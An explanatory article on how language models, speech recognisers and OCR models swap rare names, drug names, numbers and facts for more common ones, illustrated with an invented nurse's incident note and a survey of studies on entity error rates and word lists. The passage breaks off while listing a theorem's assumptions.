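# How Language Models Replace Rare Names, Numbers and Events with Common Ones

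## What the error is and how to recognise it

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Hospitals, police forces and companies now use them to transcribe recordings, turn transcripts into notes, and summarise long records. When a model replaces a rare name, number or event with a more common one, the mistake is hard to spot because the sentence around it still reads well.

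Take an invented case. A nurse dictates this at the end of a night shift:

> At 02:17 the infusion pump giving fomepizole stopped. Its battery had swollen and cracked the casing. I moved the patient to a second pump.

An AI system writes it up for the file:

> At 02:15 the infusion pump giving omeprazole stopped. Its battery had run down. The nurse moved the patient to a second pump.

Omeprazole, which millions of people take daily to reduce stomach acid, is much more widely used than fomepizole, an antidote for antifreeze poisoning that many wards never use. People tend to round times when they write them down, so 02:15 appears in text more often than 02:17. Batteries often run down but seldom burst their casing. If the file records a burst battery as a flat one, a safety officer who reads it will remind the ward to charge its pumps, and the dangerous battery will stay in use.

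Each of these changes is a *frequency swap*, in which the model replaces a rare detail with a common substitute. A rare detail is a name, number, term or event that seldom appears in the model's training text. A common substitute is a more frequent item of the same kind, so the model replaces a drug with another drug, for example.

### What does not count as a swap

Several other errors can hit the same word in the nurse's note.

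| What the draft has where the nurse said "fomepizole" | Error |
|---|---|
| "omeprazole" | Frequency swap |
| No drug at all: "the infusion pump stopped" | Omission |
| "an antidote" | Over-broad wording |
| "fomepazole" | Misspelling |
| "fomepizole and thiamine", though nobody mentioned thiamine | Free invention |

The distinctions matter because reviewers catch these errors in different ways. A checklist can catch a missing drug. A vague phrase such as "an antidote" is true but can't be acted on. Rare drug names are also misspelled, but a misspelling often looks wrong on the page. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described correcting misspelled "less common medications", including chemotherapy infusions. When a detail has been swapped, the reviewer has to recover the original, which doesn't exist for an invented detail.

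Published error counts seldom separate swaps from other errors. *Beyond human ears*, an article on AI scribes (software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations), sorts their failures into fabrications, omissions and misinterpretations. A swapped drug name would probably count as a misinterpretation, along with errors unrelated to frequency. In a test on simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counted 46 wrong entries out of 2,160, of which 36 had wrong content and 10 had missing content. Some of these could be swaps. The scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", the entry most patients' records would have, and changed a strength of 145 mg to 160 mg. But the study did not test frequency, so it can't show whether commonness contributed to the errors.

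Swaps do not appear in every evaluation. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it covered and over-general wording in three, but no errors in names or numbers. This may be because ordinary primary-care conversations contain few rare details.

Speech-recognition researchers use a coarser scheme of substitutions, deletions and insertions. A frequency swap in a transcript is one kind of substitution. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined a current recogniser's transcripts of thirteen young British men with regional accents. They judged that most of the substitutions lost the original meaning. Many also made no sense, which gives a reader a chance to notice them. A frequency swap is harder to notice because it reads well even though the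 original meaning is lost.

### Direction is the mark

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) lists fomepizole and omeprazole as names that people confuse. If resemblance alone caused the confusion, each name should replace the other about equally often. In a frequency swap, the common item replaces the rare one more often than the reverse. Establishing this pattern requires counting errors in both directions, from equal numbers of rare and common originals, so a single error isn't enough.

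*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, provides the most direct evidence that models favour likely words over correct ones. The researchers took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to an unlikely word with nearly the same spelling. They then enciphered the sentences by moving every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and asked the models to decode them. The cipher has exactly one right answer, so a word's likelihood should not matter. Both models still produced the likely look-alike more often than the correct word. In a sentence about collaborating with otters, "otters" became "others". In a related test, GPT-4 decoded the name Annathon as Annabeth.

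Systems also sometimes replace a common word with a rarer one. GPT-4 decoded "Indonesia" as "Indianapolis", almost certainly the rarer name, and Harrington and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a recogniser turned "dessert" into "Giza". Replacing rare words with common ones is a tendency, so showing that a particular system has it requires counting its errors in both directions.

The tendency persists in at least some newer models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the earlier work on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed earlier models overall but still did better on likely text than on unlikely text. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept multiple-choice questions fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong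 answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% when every wrong answer was more popular than the right one and 67.3% when every wrong answer was less popular, which suggests that popular wrong answers drew it away from the right one. The study also reports that mistakes in the harder condition land on popular names, but this is much weaker evidence because no other wrong answers were available there. Llama-3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 45.5% and 44.9% in the same two conditions, so more popular wrong answers did not lower its score.

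In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other recent models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted only one. The wrong scientist was the more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the mistakes. This counts against the simplest explanation, that models favour the more famous name. The researchers suggest that overall fame matters less than a specific association, such as the one between a person and a prize or an institution. That seems right, so "common" in the definition has to mean common in the particular setting, as the word "fomepizole" is in a toxicology handbook.

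In the same study, Hu and colleagues used a smaller open model to test whether uncertainty or disagreement in its output could reveal wrong answers. These methods scored between 0.528 and 0.580, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A checker that had both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987. A reviewer who has only the finished text is similarly limited. At best, they may notice a common detail that doesn't fit its context, such as a stomach drug as the main treatment for antifreeze poisoning, but they need the source to confirm the swap.

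### Why the common item wins

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it to improve its predictions. It gets far more practice with frequent items than with rare ones. Outsiders seldom know exactly what text a model was trained on, so researchers estimate its exposure to an item by *corpus frequency*, which is how often the item occurs in some large body of text.

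The usual measure of how common a word is is called *Zipf frequency*, a logarithmic scale on which each extra point means ten times as common. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) explains that a word at Zipf 3 occurs about once per million words, so a word at Zipf 6 occurs about once per thousand. A small number of words make up most of any text, and the remaining, rare words form the *long tail*. In the human text that *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) used as a benchmark, words below Zipf 4 made up about 11.5% of the total, although each of them occurs less than once in 100,000 words.

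Language models tend to give rare words lower probabilities, but this does not always lead to errors. White and Arase built matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from common, rare and very rare words. Models gave sentences steadily lower probabilities as the words got rarer, but their accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words. When both sentences in a pair contain rare words, both become less probable, so errors are more likely when a rare word competes with a common one.

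*Embers of Autoregression* frames that competition with Bayes' rule. The *prior* is what the model expects before it takes account of the evidence in front of it, and the evidence is the recording, scan or text. In the form of odds:

P(common | input) / P(rare | input) = [P(common) / P(rare)] × [P(input | common) / P(input | rare)]

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for omeprazole over fomepizole, a gap of three Zipf points. A nurse says "fomepizole" on a muffled recording, and the recorded sound is 200 times likelier if the word was "fomepizole" than if it was "omeprazole". Multiplying 1,000 by 1/200 gives 5, so the odds are still 5 to 1 for omeprazole, even though the recording is evidence for the right drug. Now suppose the nurse types the name, and the evidence for fomepizole is 100,000 to 1. The same calculation gives 1/100, so the odds are 100 to 1 for fomepizole. With this prior,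 the result is the wrong drug whenever the evidence for fomepizole is weaker than 1,000 to 1.

This is a simplification with invented numbers. *Embers of Autoregression* uses the rule to frame the problem and does not claim that a model stores a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them. A real model can also give the evidence the wrong weight, which is how it can get a cipher wrong even when there is only one right answer.

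Still, the arithmetic may explain why models usually copy clean text correctly but make errors on noisy input. When Hu and colleagues gave models only the two scientists' names, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. When they put both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Speech is harder. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a recogniser missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. Copying can also fail, though. *Embers of Autoregression* cites earlier work in which models often corrected a typing error in a sentence they were asked to repeat.

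### From probabilities to words

A model's output depends on both the probabilities it assigns to candidate words and the *decoding* rule that chooses among them. *Greedy choice* always takes the most probable candidate, while *sampling* draws one at random, in proportion to its probability.

Suppose the right word is rare and has probability 0.30, a common rival has 0.45, and other candidates share the remaining 0.25. Greedy choice would write the common word in every draft, so running the system again would not reveal the error. Over a hundred drafts, sampling would write the rare word about thirty times, the common one about forty-five times and something else in the rest, so it would still be wrong about seventy times. If the rare word had 0.45 and its rival 0.30, greedy choice would be right every time and sampling less than half the time.

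The decoding rule greatly affects how often a model uses rare words. Yang and Pan changed only the decoding rule on a single copy of GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, and its use of words below Zipf 4 ranged from 0.00 to 1.27 times the human rate. The model was generating text freely, with no source to match, so a higher rate doesn't mean that more of the rare words were correct.

The researchers mainly studied ELF, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. They fed it human text with noise added. The share of rare words that disappeared rose from 7% where the strongest rival word had the least probability to 92% where it had the most. The rival replaced the rare word in 31.8% of the losses. Other losses can produce strings that are not words, and one ELF summary reported that a Barcelona president called "Neyll" had resigned. ELF averages its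 candidates instead of choosing among them, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary chat models. The results do suggest that swapped and garbled names can both result from the same competition between candidate words, and that a reviewer who keeps finding mangled rare names should check the well-formed ones too.

### An early case: Tunisia and Norway

Researchers saw this problem in machine translation years before chatbots. In *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016) report that their neural system translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway". It also turned a question about extramarital affairs into one about soccer, and a request to put "fragile things" in a safe place into a wish to take out some valuables. In the last example, the first mistake led the system to mistranslate the rest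 of the sentence.

They attributed the error to the way neural systems represent words, as lists of numbers that are similar for similar words. This lets a system apply what it learns about one country name to another, but it can also lead the system to substitute one country name for another. Older phrase-based systems, which looked up word pairs they had seen in training, rarely made this kind of mistake.

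The Tunisia case is a good example of a fluent substitution, but it is weaker evidence that systems replace rare words with more common ones, because Arthur and colleagues describe Tunisia as a low-frequency word and give no count for Norway. On travel phrases, the neural system recovered 17.4% of rare words (those with fewer than eight occurrences), while a phrase-based system recovered 27.0%. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the neural system did better, with 17.7% against 13.9%. When they gave the neural system a word list derived automatically from its own training data, its recovery rose to 50% on the travel phrases but only to 19.3% on the Kyoto articles. At least for the travel phrases, the training data already contained much of the missing information.

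### Where a detail can go missing

An AI-written record usually passes through several steps, and the same wrong word can enter at any of them. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes, describes software that first turns sound into a transcript and then turns the transcript into a draft note. The transcript depends on both the sound and associations from earlier data. If the wrong word, "omeprazole", is already in the transcript, a reviewer who compares it with the note will see that they match, and can find the error only by checking the recording or asking the nurse.

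A second possibility is that the model supplies the name from memory. If the nurse says only "the antifreeze antidote" and the system gives the drug's name, that name comes from the model's training, and no document in the case can confirm it.

The transcript may also spell "fomepizole" correctly while the draft has "omeprazole". In that case, the model made the error when it read the transcript, and comparing the two line by line will reveal it.

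The last possibility is that the system filled a gap. The nurse may never have given a time, and the system wrote 02:15, a plausible value, because the incident form required one. The true time was 02:17, but neither the recording nor the transcript contains it, so the reviewer would have to get it from the pump's log.

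## Checking text taken from recordings, scans and images

If "omeprazole" gets into the transcript of the nurse's recording, it will also appear in every document drafted from that transcript, such as a clinical note or a police report. Errors from a misread drug chart spread in the same way. People usually judge a transcript's reliability by its *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Rare details hardly affect this rate, so a system can score well and still get many of them wrong.

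### How a good score hides wrong names

The October 2026 study *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* shows that speech recognisers miss very rare words far more often than common ones. Before testing synthetic speech, their main aim, the researchers ran three recognisers on human recordings and grouped the words by Zipf frequency. Common words scored 4.5 or above, and very rare ones scored below 2.5, which means they occur less than once in about three million words. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the main recogniser missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. The other two, one of them a version of OpenAI's Whisper, missed 31.8% and 30.3% of the very rare words. On FLEURS, a set of read sentences with more names and numbers, the main recogniser missed 3.2% of common words and 66.7% of very rare ones, although the second figure is based on only 60 words.

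Only some of these misses are frequency swaps. All three recognisers turned the dialect word "hisself" into "himself", which is a swap. On synthetic readings, the main recogniser also swapped "stile" for "style", but it garbled the name "Veolan" into something that is not a word. The study doesn't count swaps separately from other misses, so the swap rate is below 32.9%, but we don't know by how much.

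To see how the misses disappear into the total, take a transcript of 1,000 words, 20 of them very rare, and treat the other 980 as common. At the LibriSpeech rates:

- common words missed: 980 × 0.015 = 14.7
- very rare words missed: 20 × 0.329 = 6.6
- total: 21.3 errors, or a word error rate of about 2.1%

Extra words would raise the error rate slightly. A third of the rare words are wrong, although most people would consider a transcript with a 2.1% error rate excellent. If the recogniser got all 20 rare words right, the rate would fall only to 1.5%. A different recogniser that missed 60% of the rare words and 0.9% of the others would also score 2.1%, even though it would get nearly twice as many rare words wrong.

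The *entity error rate* is a better measure, which applies the same formula only to words that belong to names, products, drugs and other entities. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) reports both measures for five recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls, where entity words make up 1.75% of all words.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Entity error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Transcribe | 9.11% | 22.97% |
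| Speechmatics | 10.07% | 16.47% |
| AssemblyAI | 11.68% | 13.73% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 12.34% | 15.88% |
| Deepgram | 14.70% | 13.93% |

Of the five systems, the one with the lowest word error rate was the worst at names. Deepgram made the most errors overall but was second best on entities.

The entity error rate also includes misspellings and omissions, and many entities are common names, so it is still not a swap rate. Finding the swaps means reading the wrong words themselves, and published error categories don't help much. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) sorted the errors of eleven dictation systems by a fixed set of rules. It has categories for names, number formats and "near-misses", which are wrong words one or two letters away from the right one, but no category for a common word in place of a rare one. "Omeprazole" is three letter changes away from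 "fomepizole", so under these rules it would count as an ordinary wrong word.

All eleven systems wrote names correctly less often than other words, but only Deepgram's gap was clearly larger than chance would explain. Deepgram got 81.4% of name words right, against 91.1% of other words. That gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its word error rate, because names made up just 183 of the 10,776 words. The test used one speaker and included familiar names such as Maria, so it may understate the problem for rare ones.

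### Numbers

Some number "errors" are harmless. Mansoor and colleagues scored numbers exactly as written, so "seven" for "7" counted as an error. One system wrote 68% of the numbers that should have been digits as words, but with the right value each time.

Systems vary widely in how often they get values wrong. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) built artificial business meetings for which they knew every number in advance. From the audio alone, a system made from OpenAI models recovered 68% of the numbers and 68% of the technical terms, while a system made from Google's Gemini models recovered 96% of the numbers and 81% of the technical terms.

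Neither study reports whether the wrong numbers were rounder than the right ones, as they would be if a model had replaced rare figures with common ones, such as 02:17 with 02:15. A reviewer can test for this by listening to every time, dose and measurement in a sample of recordings and counting how often an exact figure became round in the transcript and how often a round figure became exact. Checking only the round figures in the transcript would miss the second kind of error. Speakers also round numbers themselves, so a transcript full of round times may be accurate.

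### Clear print can still come out wrong

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Traditional OCR engines work mainly from the shapes of the characters. Many organisations are now replacing them with vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and transcribe the page one token at a time. These models often make fewer errors, but the language model's prior, which favours common text, also influences their output.

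A blurred scan is the obvious explanation for a misread word. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, designed a test called FaithC4 that rules it out. They took 1,455 passages of web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean, and changed about 5% of the characters in each. There were three kinds of change:

- scrambling the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd" (English and Korean only)
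- replacing characters with similar-looking ones, as in "stsndord"
- replacing characters with random ones, as in "xkpmewqi"

The researchers then printed each passage on a single page in clean, legible type, along with an unaltered version for comparison, and had 15 systems extract the text. Eight were general-purpose vision-language models, five were vision-language models specialised for OCR, and two were traditional engines (Tesseract and docTR). The prompt for the general-purpose models did not mention the alterations. The altered text was the correct answer, so a system that restored the original word made an error.

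On English pages with scrambled words, neither the traditional engines nor Google's Gemini-3-Flash restored any of the original words. The reported rewriting rate was 27% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, and 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, an OCR model.

Those last two figures appear to be shares of the errors on altered words, not shares of all altered words, as the paper describes them. The four error categories add up to 100%, which leaves no room for words that a system read correctly, and the paper elsewhere gives error rates on altered words of only 3.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and 4.8% for olmOCR-2-7B. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that Qwen3.5-4B rewrote about 0.8% of the altered words and olmOCR-2-7B about 2.8%. An English page had roughly 44 scrambled words, so Qwen3.5-4B rewrote about one word every three pages and olmOCR-2-7B slightly more than one per page.

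This is much lower than 59%, but it is enough to matter in a long file, and the rewritten words look normal. A scrambled word is also a more extreme case than a rare name, because it almost never occurs in text and closely resembles a common word.

Models can replace real words in the same way. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced words in English documents with odd ones of similar shape and gave the pages to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses page images heavily. It read "Squeaker" as "Square". The odd words lowered its precision by an average of 11.2 points at its strongest compression setting, but by only 0.6 points at the weakest setting the researchers tried. This fits the odds calculation in the previous section, where a system relies more on its prior when it has less evidence from the page. Anyone who has to use such a model for names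 should avoid its strongest compression setting.

At the strongest compression, DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% on pages of random letters, while PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional engine, lost only 4.9 points.

### Which words are most at risk

Lee and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it. The model gave the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9% of cases when they had scrambled the letters and in 6.0% when they had used similar-looking letters, but never when the letters were random. A random string has no common word close enough to replace it, so the danger is greatest for a rare word that looks like a common one.

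The model rewrote short scrambled words most often: between 7.6% and 10.0% of those with four to six letters, compared with 3.2% of those with seven and none with eight or more. These results don't show that long drug names are safe. Only 138 of the words had eight letters or more, so a rate of 1% or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed. Scrambling also changes a long word more than a short one, whereas two long drug names can be only three letter changes apart, as "fomepizole" and "omeprazole" are.

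The researchers then looked for where in the model the rewriting happens. The model passes its input through 36 layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers representing the input. The researchers compared these numbers for the original and altered pages at regular intervals through the layers. The numbers were almost identical up to layer 12 and diverged from layer 16 onwards, most for random letters and least for scrambled ones. Of the 20 scrambled words the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter whose numbers had changed least by the last layer.

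In some early and late layers, the model gave more weight to the highlighted part of the image when the word was altered. This suggests that the unusual spelling had some effect inside the model, even when it didn't reach the output. The last-layer finding is less informative than it sounds, because the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token. When the model is about to write the original word, that layer's numbers will almost necessarily resemble those for the original page.

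Models also misread more of the unaltered words when other words on the page were scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with scrambled words, about seven times the rate. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages. With scrambled words on the page, the error rate for unaltered words rose to 2.18% for Qwen3.5-4B but only 0.41% for Gemini-3-Flash. A trial on clean documents would not have shown this difference, so a buyer should run the trial on the most unusual documents the system will have to read.

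### What happens in real archives

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 system configurations on 175 pages from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Investigators use this archive to identify victims, so a wrong name can do harm. Vision-language models had the lowest typical error rates. The best one got 1.7% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional engine.

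But some of the models replaced a person's name with someone else's, or one country with another. In most of these cases the original was clearly legible, and the general-purpose models had been instructed not to invent missing text. Replacing a whole name changes only a few characters, so it barely affects the score.

The researchers give examples without counting them, and they don't say whether the replacements were more common than the originals, though one observation suggests that some were. Surya, an OCR model, often read unclear Spanish words as English ones, which may reflect a prior towards English text.

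Studies of other scripts give stronger evidence of the size of the effect. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and measured how far each system's output differed from the page. In Greek, the character error rate rose by 13 to 42 points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the traditional engines. In Arabic, it rose by 11 to 26 points for the models and by 3 to 6 points for the engines. The researchers point out that the models may be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences, which would raise the error rate without any rewriting.

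They also tested whether whole-word substitutions occur when a model relies too little on the image. For each token in the Greek output, they compared the probability the model gave it with and without the image. Fluent wrong words depended less on the image than small letter confusions did in olmOCR-2-7B, but more in Qwen3-VL-8B. So measuring how much a model relied on the image would not dependably find substitutions in every system.

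Vision-language models can make a similar mistake with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. The models tended to report the usual count. The paper first appeared in 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, if a model describes inspection photographs, a person should check any count that has a well-known normal value.

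### Giving the system a word list

The most direct remedy is to give the recogniser a list of rare words likely to come up, such as the drugs a ward stocks or the names of people at a meeting. Researchers call this *context biasing*. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, added two versions of it to Whisper. The stronger one cut the error rate on listed words by 48% to 88%, depending on the recordings, and barely changed the error rate on other words. On YouTube recordings, the error rate on listed words fell from 48.1% to 5.7%.

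Those results come from favourable tests, in which the list always contained the rare words in the recording. When Huber and Waibel left out the right words and supplied 250 others, the same method did worse than it did with no list. On earnings calls, its error rate on rare words rose from 18.7% to 29.0%. Most of the extra errors that long lists caused were insertions, in which the system wrote a listed word that nobody had said.

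The other version has a built-in option for "nothing on the list applies". Its gains were smaller, at 37% to 70%, but with the wrong list its error rate on the earnings calls rose only to 22.0%. This version may be the better choice for a record that someone might later use as evidence.

Newer speech models accept the list as part of a written prompt, and long lists cause them to make more errors. On the YouTube recordings, VibeVoice-ASR got 4.2% of listed words wrong when the list held only words that occur in the audio, and 27.9% wrong when it also held 250 others. On the earnings calls, using another model to remove listed words that don't occur in the audio reduced VibeVoice-ASR's error rate with the long list from 16.4% to 12.1%. A short list for each ward or case is therefore safer than one long list for the whole hospital.

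Kumar and Sachdeva instead correct the transcript afterwards, which also works with commercial recognisers that can't take a list. Their system, RECOVER, gives a language model five transcripts of the same audio and a list of known names. The model can only replace a phrase with an entry from the list, and the two must be at least 50% alike in spelling. A language model can then reject the change in a further check. With five Whisper transcripts, RECOVER cut the entity error rate on earnings calls from 15.9% to 9.8%. The reduction was 23% on medical speech and 49% on the best of the five test sets.

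RECOVER found many missing names but also wrote some in the wrong place, so on the test set where it did best, the share of names in the transcript that were correct fell from 97.6% to 91.7%.

Suppose the hospital's list contains omeprazole but not fomepizole, and Whisper correctly transcribes "fomepizole" from the nurse's recording. The two names are 70% alike by RECOVER's spelling measure, so the spelling rule would allow the system to replace the right drug with the wrong one. Only the language model's check could prevent this replacement. Before using such a list, someone should look for missing names that resemble the ones on it.

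An incomplete list also limits the benefit. In a test with a smaller language model, RECOVER cut the entity error rate by 28% with the full list and by 8% with a quarter of it. Kumar and Sachdeva warn that if a list leaves out names from a particular community, the system will keep getting those names wrong while it improves on everyone else's.

A language model can also be asked to fix the transcript using the list but not the rules. With the same smaller model, this did slightly better on names, with an entity error rate of 10.6% compared with RECOVER's 11.4%. But it changed 5.85% of all the words, compared with 0.21% for RECOVER, and added about 1,500 deletions, compared with 400. In a legal or medical record, the small improvement on names doesn't justify the extra changes and deletions.

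Related documents can partly replace a list. When Porada and colleagues added slides, emails and voice samples to the meeting audio, the OpenAI system's recall of numbers rose from 68% to 88%. The Gemini system's recall, which had little room to improve, rose from 96% to 98%. If a speaker corrects a figure aloud, the transcript may still use the one on the slide, so a reviewer should check any number that matters against the audio.

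### Comparing independent readings

Several transcripts of the same recording are more useful when they come from different recognisers. RECOVER's entity error rate on the earnings calls fell to 7.4% when it used one transcript from each of the five recognisers in the table above. The best of those recognisers had a rate of 13.7% on its own.

For very rare words, though, agreement between recognisers is weak evidence that a transcript is correct. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, at least one of the other two recognisers correctly transcribed 54% of the LibriSpeech words that the main one missed, counting words of every frequency. Among very rare words, the main recogniser missed 32.9% and all three missed 21.6%, so the other two recovered only about a third of its misses. It is reassuring if three transcripts give the same unfamiliar name, but if they give the same common name where an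 unusual one would make more sense, someone should still listen to the recording.

A traditional OCR engine is the natural choice for a second reading of a scan, because it is less likely to replace an odd word with a familiar one. Lee and colleagues tested a related arrangement on 150 real product documents, looking for ten-character product codes that no language model could guess. The median score was 93.5% when an OCR system read the page and a language model then picked out the codes, and 68.6% when a vision-language model did both. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of models, since the two-step systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the codes and the others used much smaller models.

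Traditional engines struggle with poor scans. Tesseract got 0.3% of words wrong on FaithC4's clean English pages, but 30% on the median page of the Uruguayan microfilm. Comparing every word of a bad scan would give the reviewer too many false alarms, so it makes more sense to compare only names, numbers and other details that would change what someone does. A full comparison is practical on clean print, where a reader is also least likely to suspect a swap.

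If a vision-language model is the only option, telling it not to correct anything helps somewhat. Scrambled words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 2.04 points without that instruction and by 1.07 points with it. However, the instruction also raised the model's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, so it suits documents with many unusual words better than ordinary ones.

Asking a language model to correct the OCR output without showing it the page is riskier. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that this significantly improved four of seven systems on Greek but made six of seven worse on Arabic. The model can detect that a name is unusual but cannot check whether it is wrong, so when two readings of a name differ, someone has to look at the scan.

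## Checking rare facts the model supplies from memory

In the cases so far, the right word was somewhere in the recording or on the page. A drafting system can also add background that nobody supplied. Suppose the nurse reports only that the pump's battery burst, and the draft continues:

> The manufacturer recalled this model in 2019 over a battery fault.

The sentence about the recall came from the model's training, and nothing in the file confirms it. It looks helpful because a safety officer would want to know about a recall. If a small firm made the pump and the 2019 recall was a larger competitor's, the model has made a frequency swap.

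### Whether the model holds the fact

Two studies from 2023 shaped how researchers think about rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered less accurately when fewer training documents were relevant to the question. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that models were less accurate on questions about less popular entities. Researchers usually took these results to mean that models had failed to store the rare facts because their capacity was limited.

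Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether that is still true. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in training text. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The benchmark separates storing a fact, which the researchers call *encoding*, from recalling it. To test encoding, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then continued the sentence in one task and answered a question about it in the other. It made eight attempts at each task, and the researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half the attempts at either task were right.

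To test recall, the researchers removed the article and asked four questions, two with the Boardwalk as the answer and two with Oasis. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half its attempts. They ran the questions with and without *thinking*, in which the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25–33% without thinking (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%) and 11–12% with thinking.

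The table compares Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the pages. The last row is the row above it plus the reported gains from thinking.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking (share of encoded facts) | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking (share of encoded facts) | 95.9% | 83.4% |

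Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts the model both encoded and recalled, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Nearly all of this gap comes from recall, because encoding rare facts as often as popular ones would have raised the 60% only to 63%.

Thinking helped most with the rare facts. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. It is worth turning thinking on when using a model to suggest background, although Gemini-3-Pro still missed about one in six of the rare facts it had encoded.

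A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions, so some of the difference between the 95–98% encoding figures and the recall figures comes from the definitions. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more reliable because the same tests were used for both.

The older explanation, that the model never stored the fact, still fits small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest failed to encode 23%. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep records private should assume that the model never stored many of the rare facts it might be asked about.

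### Rare facts outside Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. A pump's battery problems are more likely to appear in a regulator's notice or on a supplier's website.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for less prominent facts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They searched for pages that disagreed with each other, then wrote 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Models had to answer without any documents.

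The best model, Kimi-K3, gave every documented answer for 52% of the questions, gave only some for another 45%, and failed on 2.4%. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 were close behind. These results support the view that the strongest models have stored many little-known facts.

The models' answers were often incomplete, though. They were more likely to leave out an account when many more web pages supported one side than the other. The researchers counted pages in their own web collection, not in the models' training data, so the link to training is indirect. In an incident report, a model might give the widely reported date of a recall and omit a later correction, so the reader wouldn't know the date was disputed.

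Averaged over 32 models, 38.7% of answers about people, organisations and events were complete, compared with only 6.2% of answers about consumer products and services. About 32% of answers in the product category failed outright. An infusion pump is more like those products than like a famous person. The average includes some very small models, so the best current ones should do better.

Even these questions could have been more obscure. The researchers kept an answer only if they could confirm it in an independent, authoritative source, so every fact in the test had appeared in more than one place.

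### How many errors to expect

Some facts appear only once in a model's training text, or not at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the errors that such facts cause. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The theorem applies to a model that has been through only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It makes these assumptions:

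- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible ones, and no answer gives any clue to another. Birthdays are a good approximation.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
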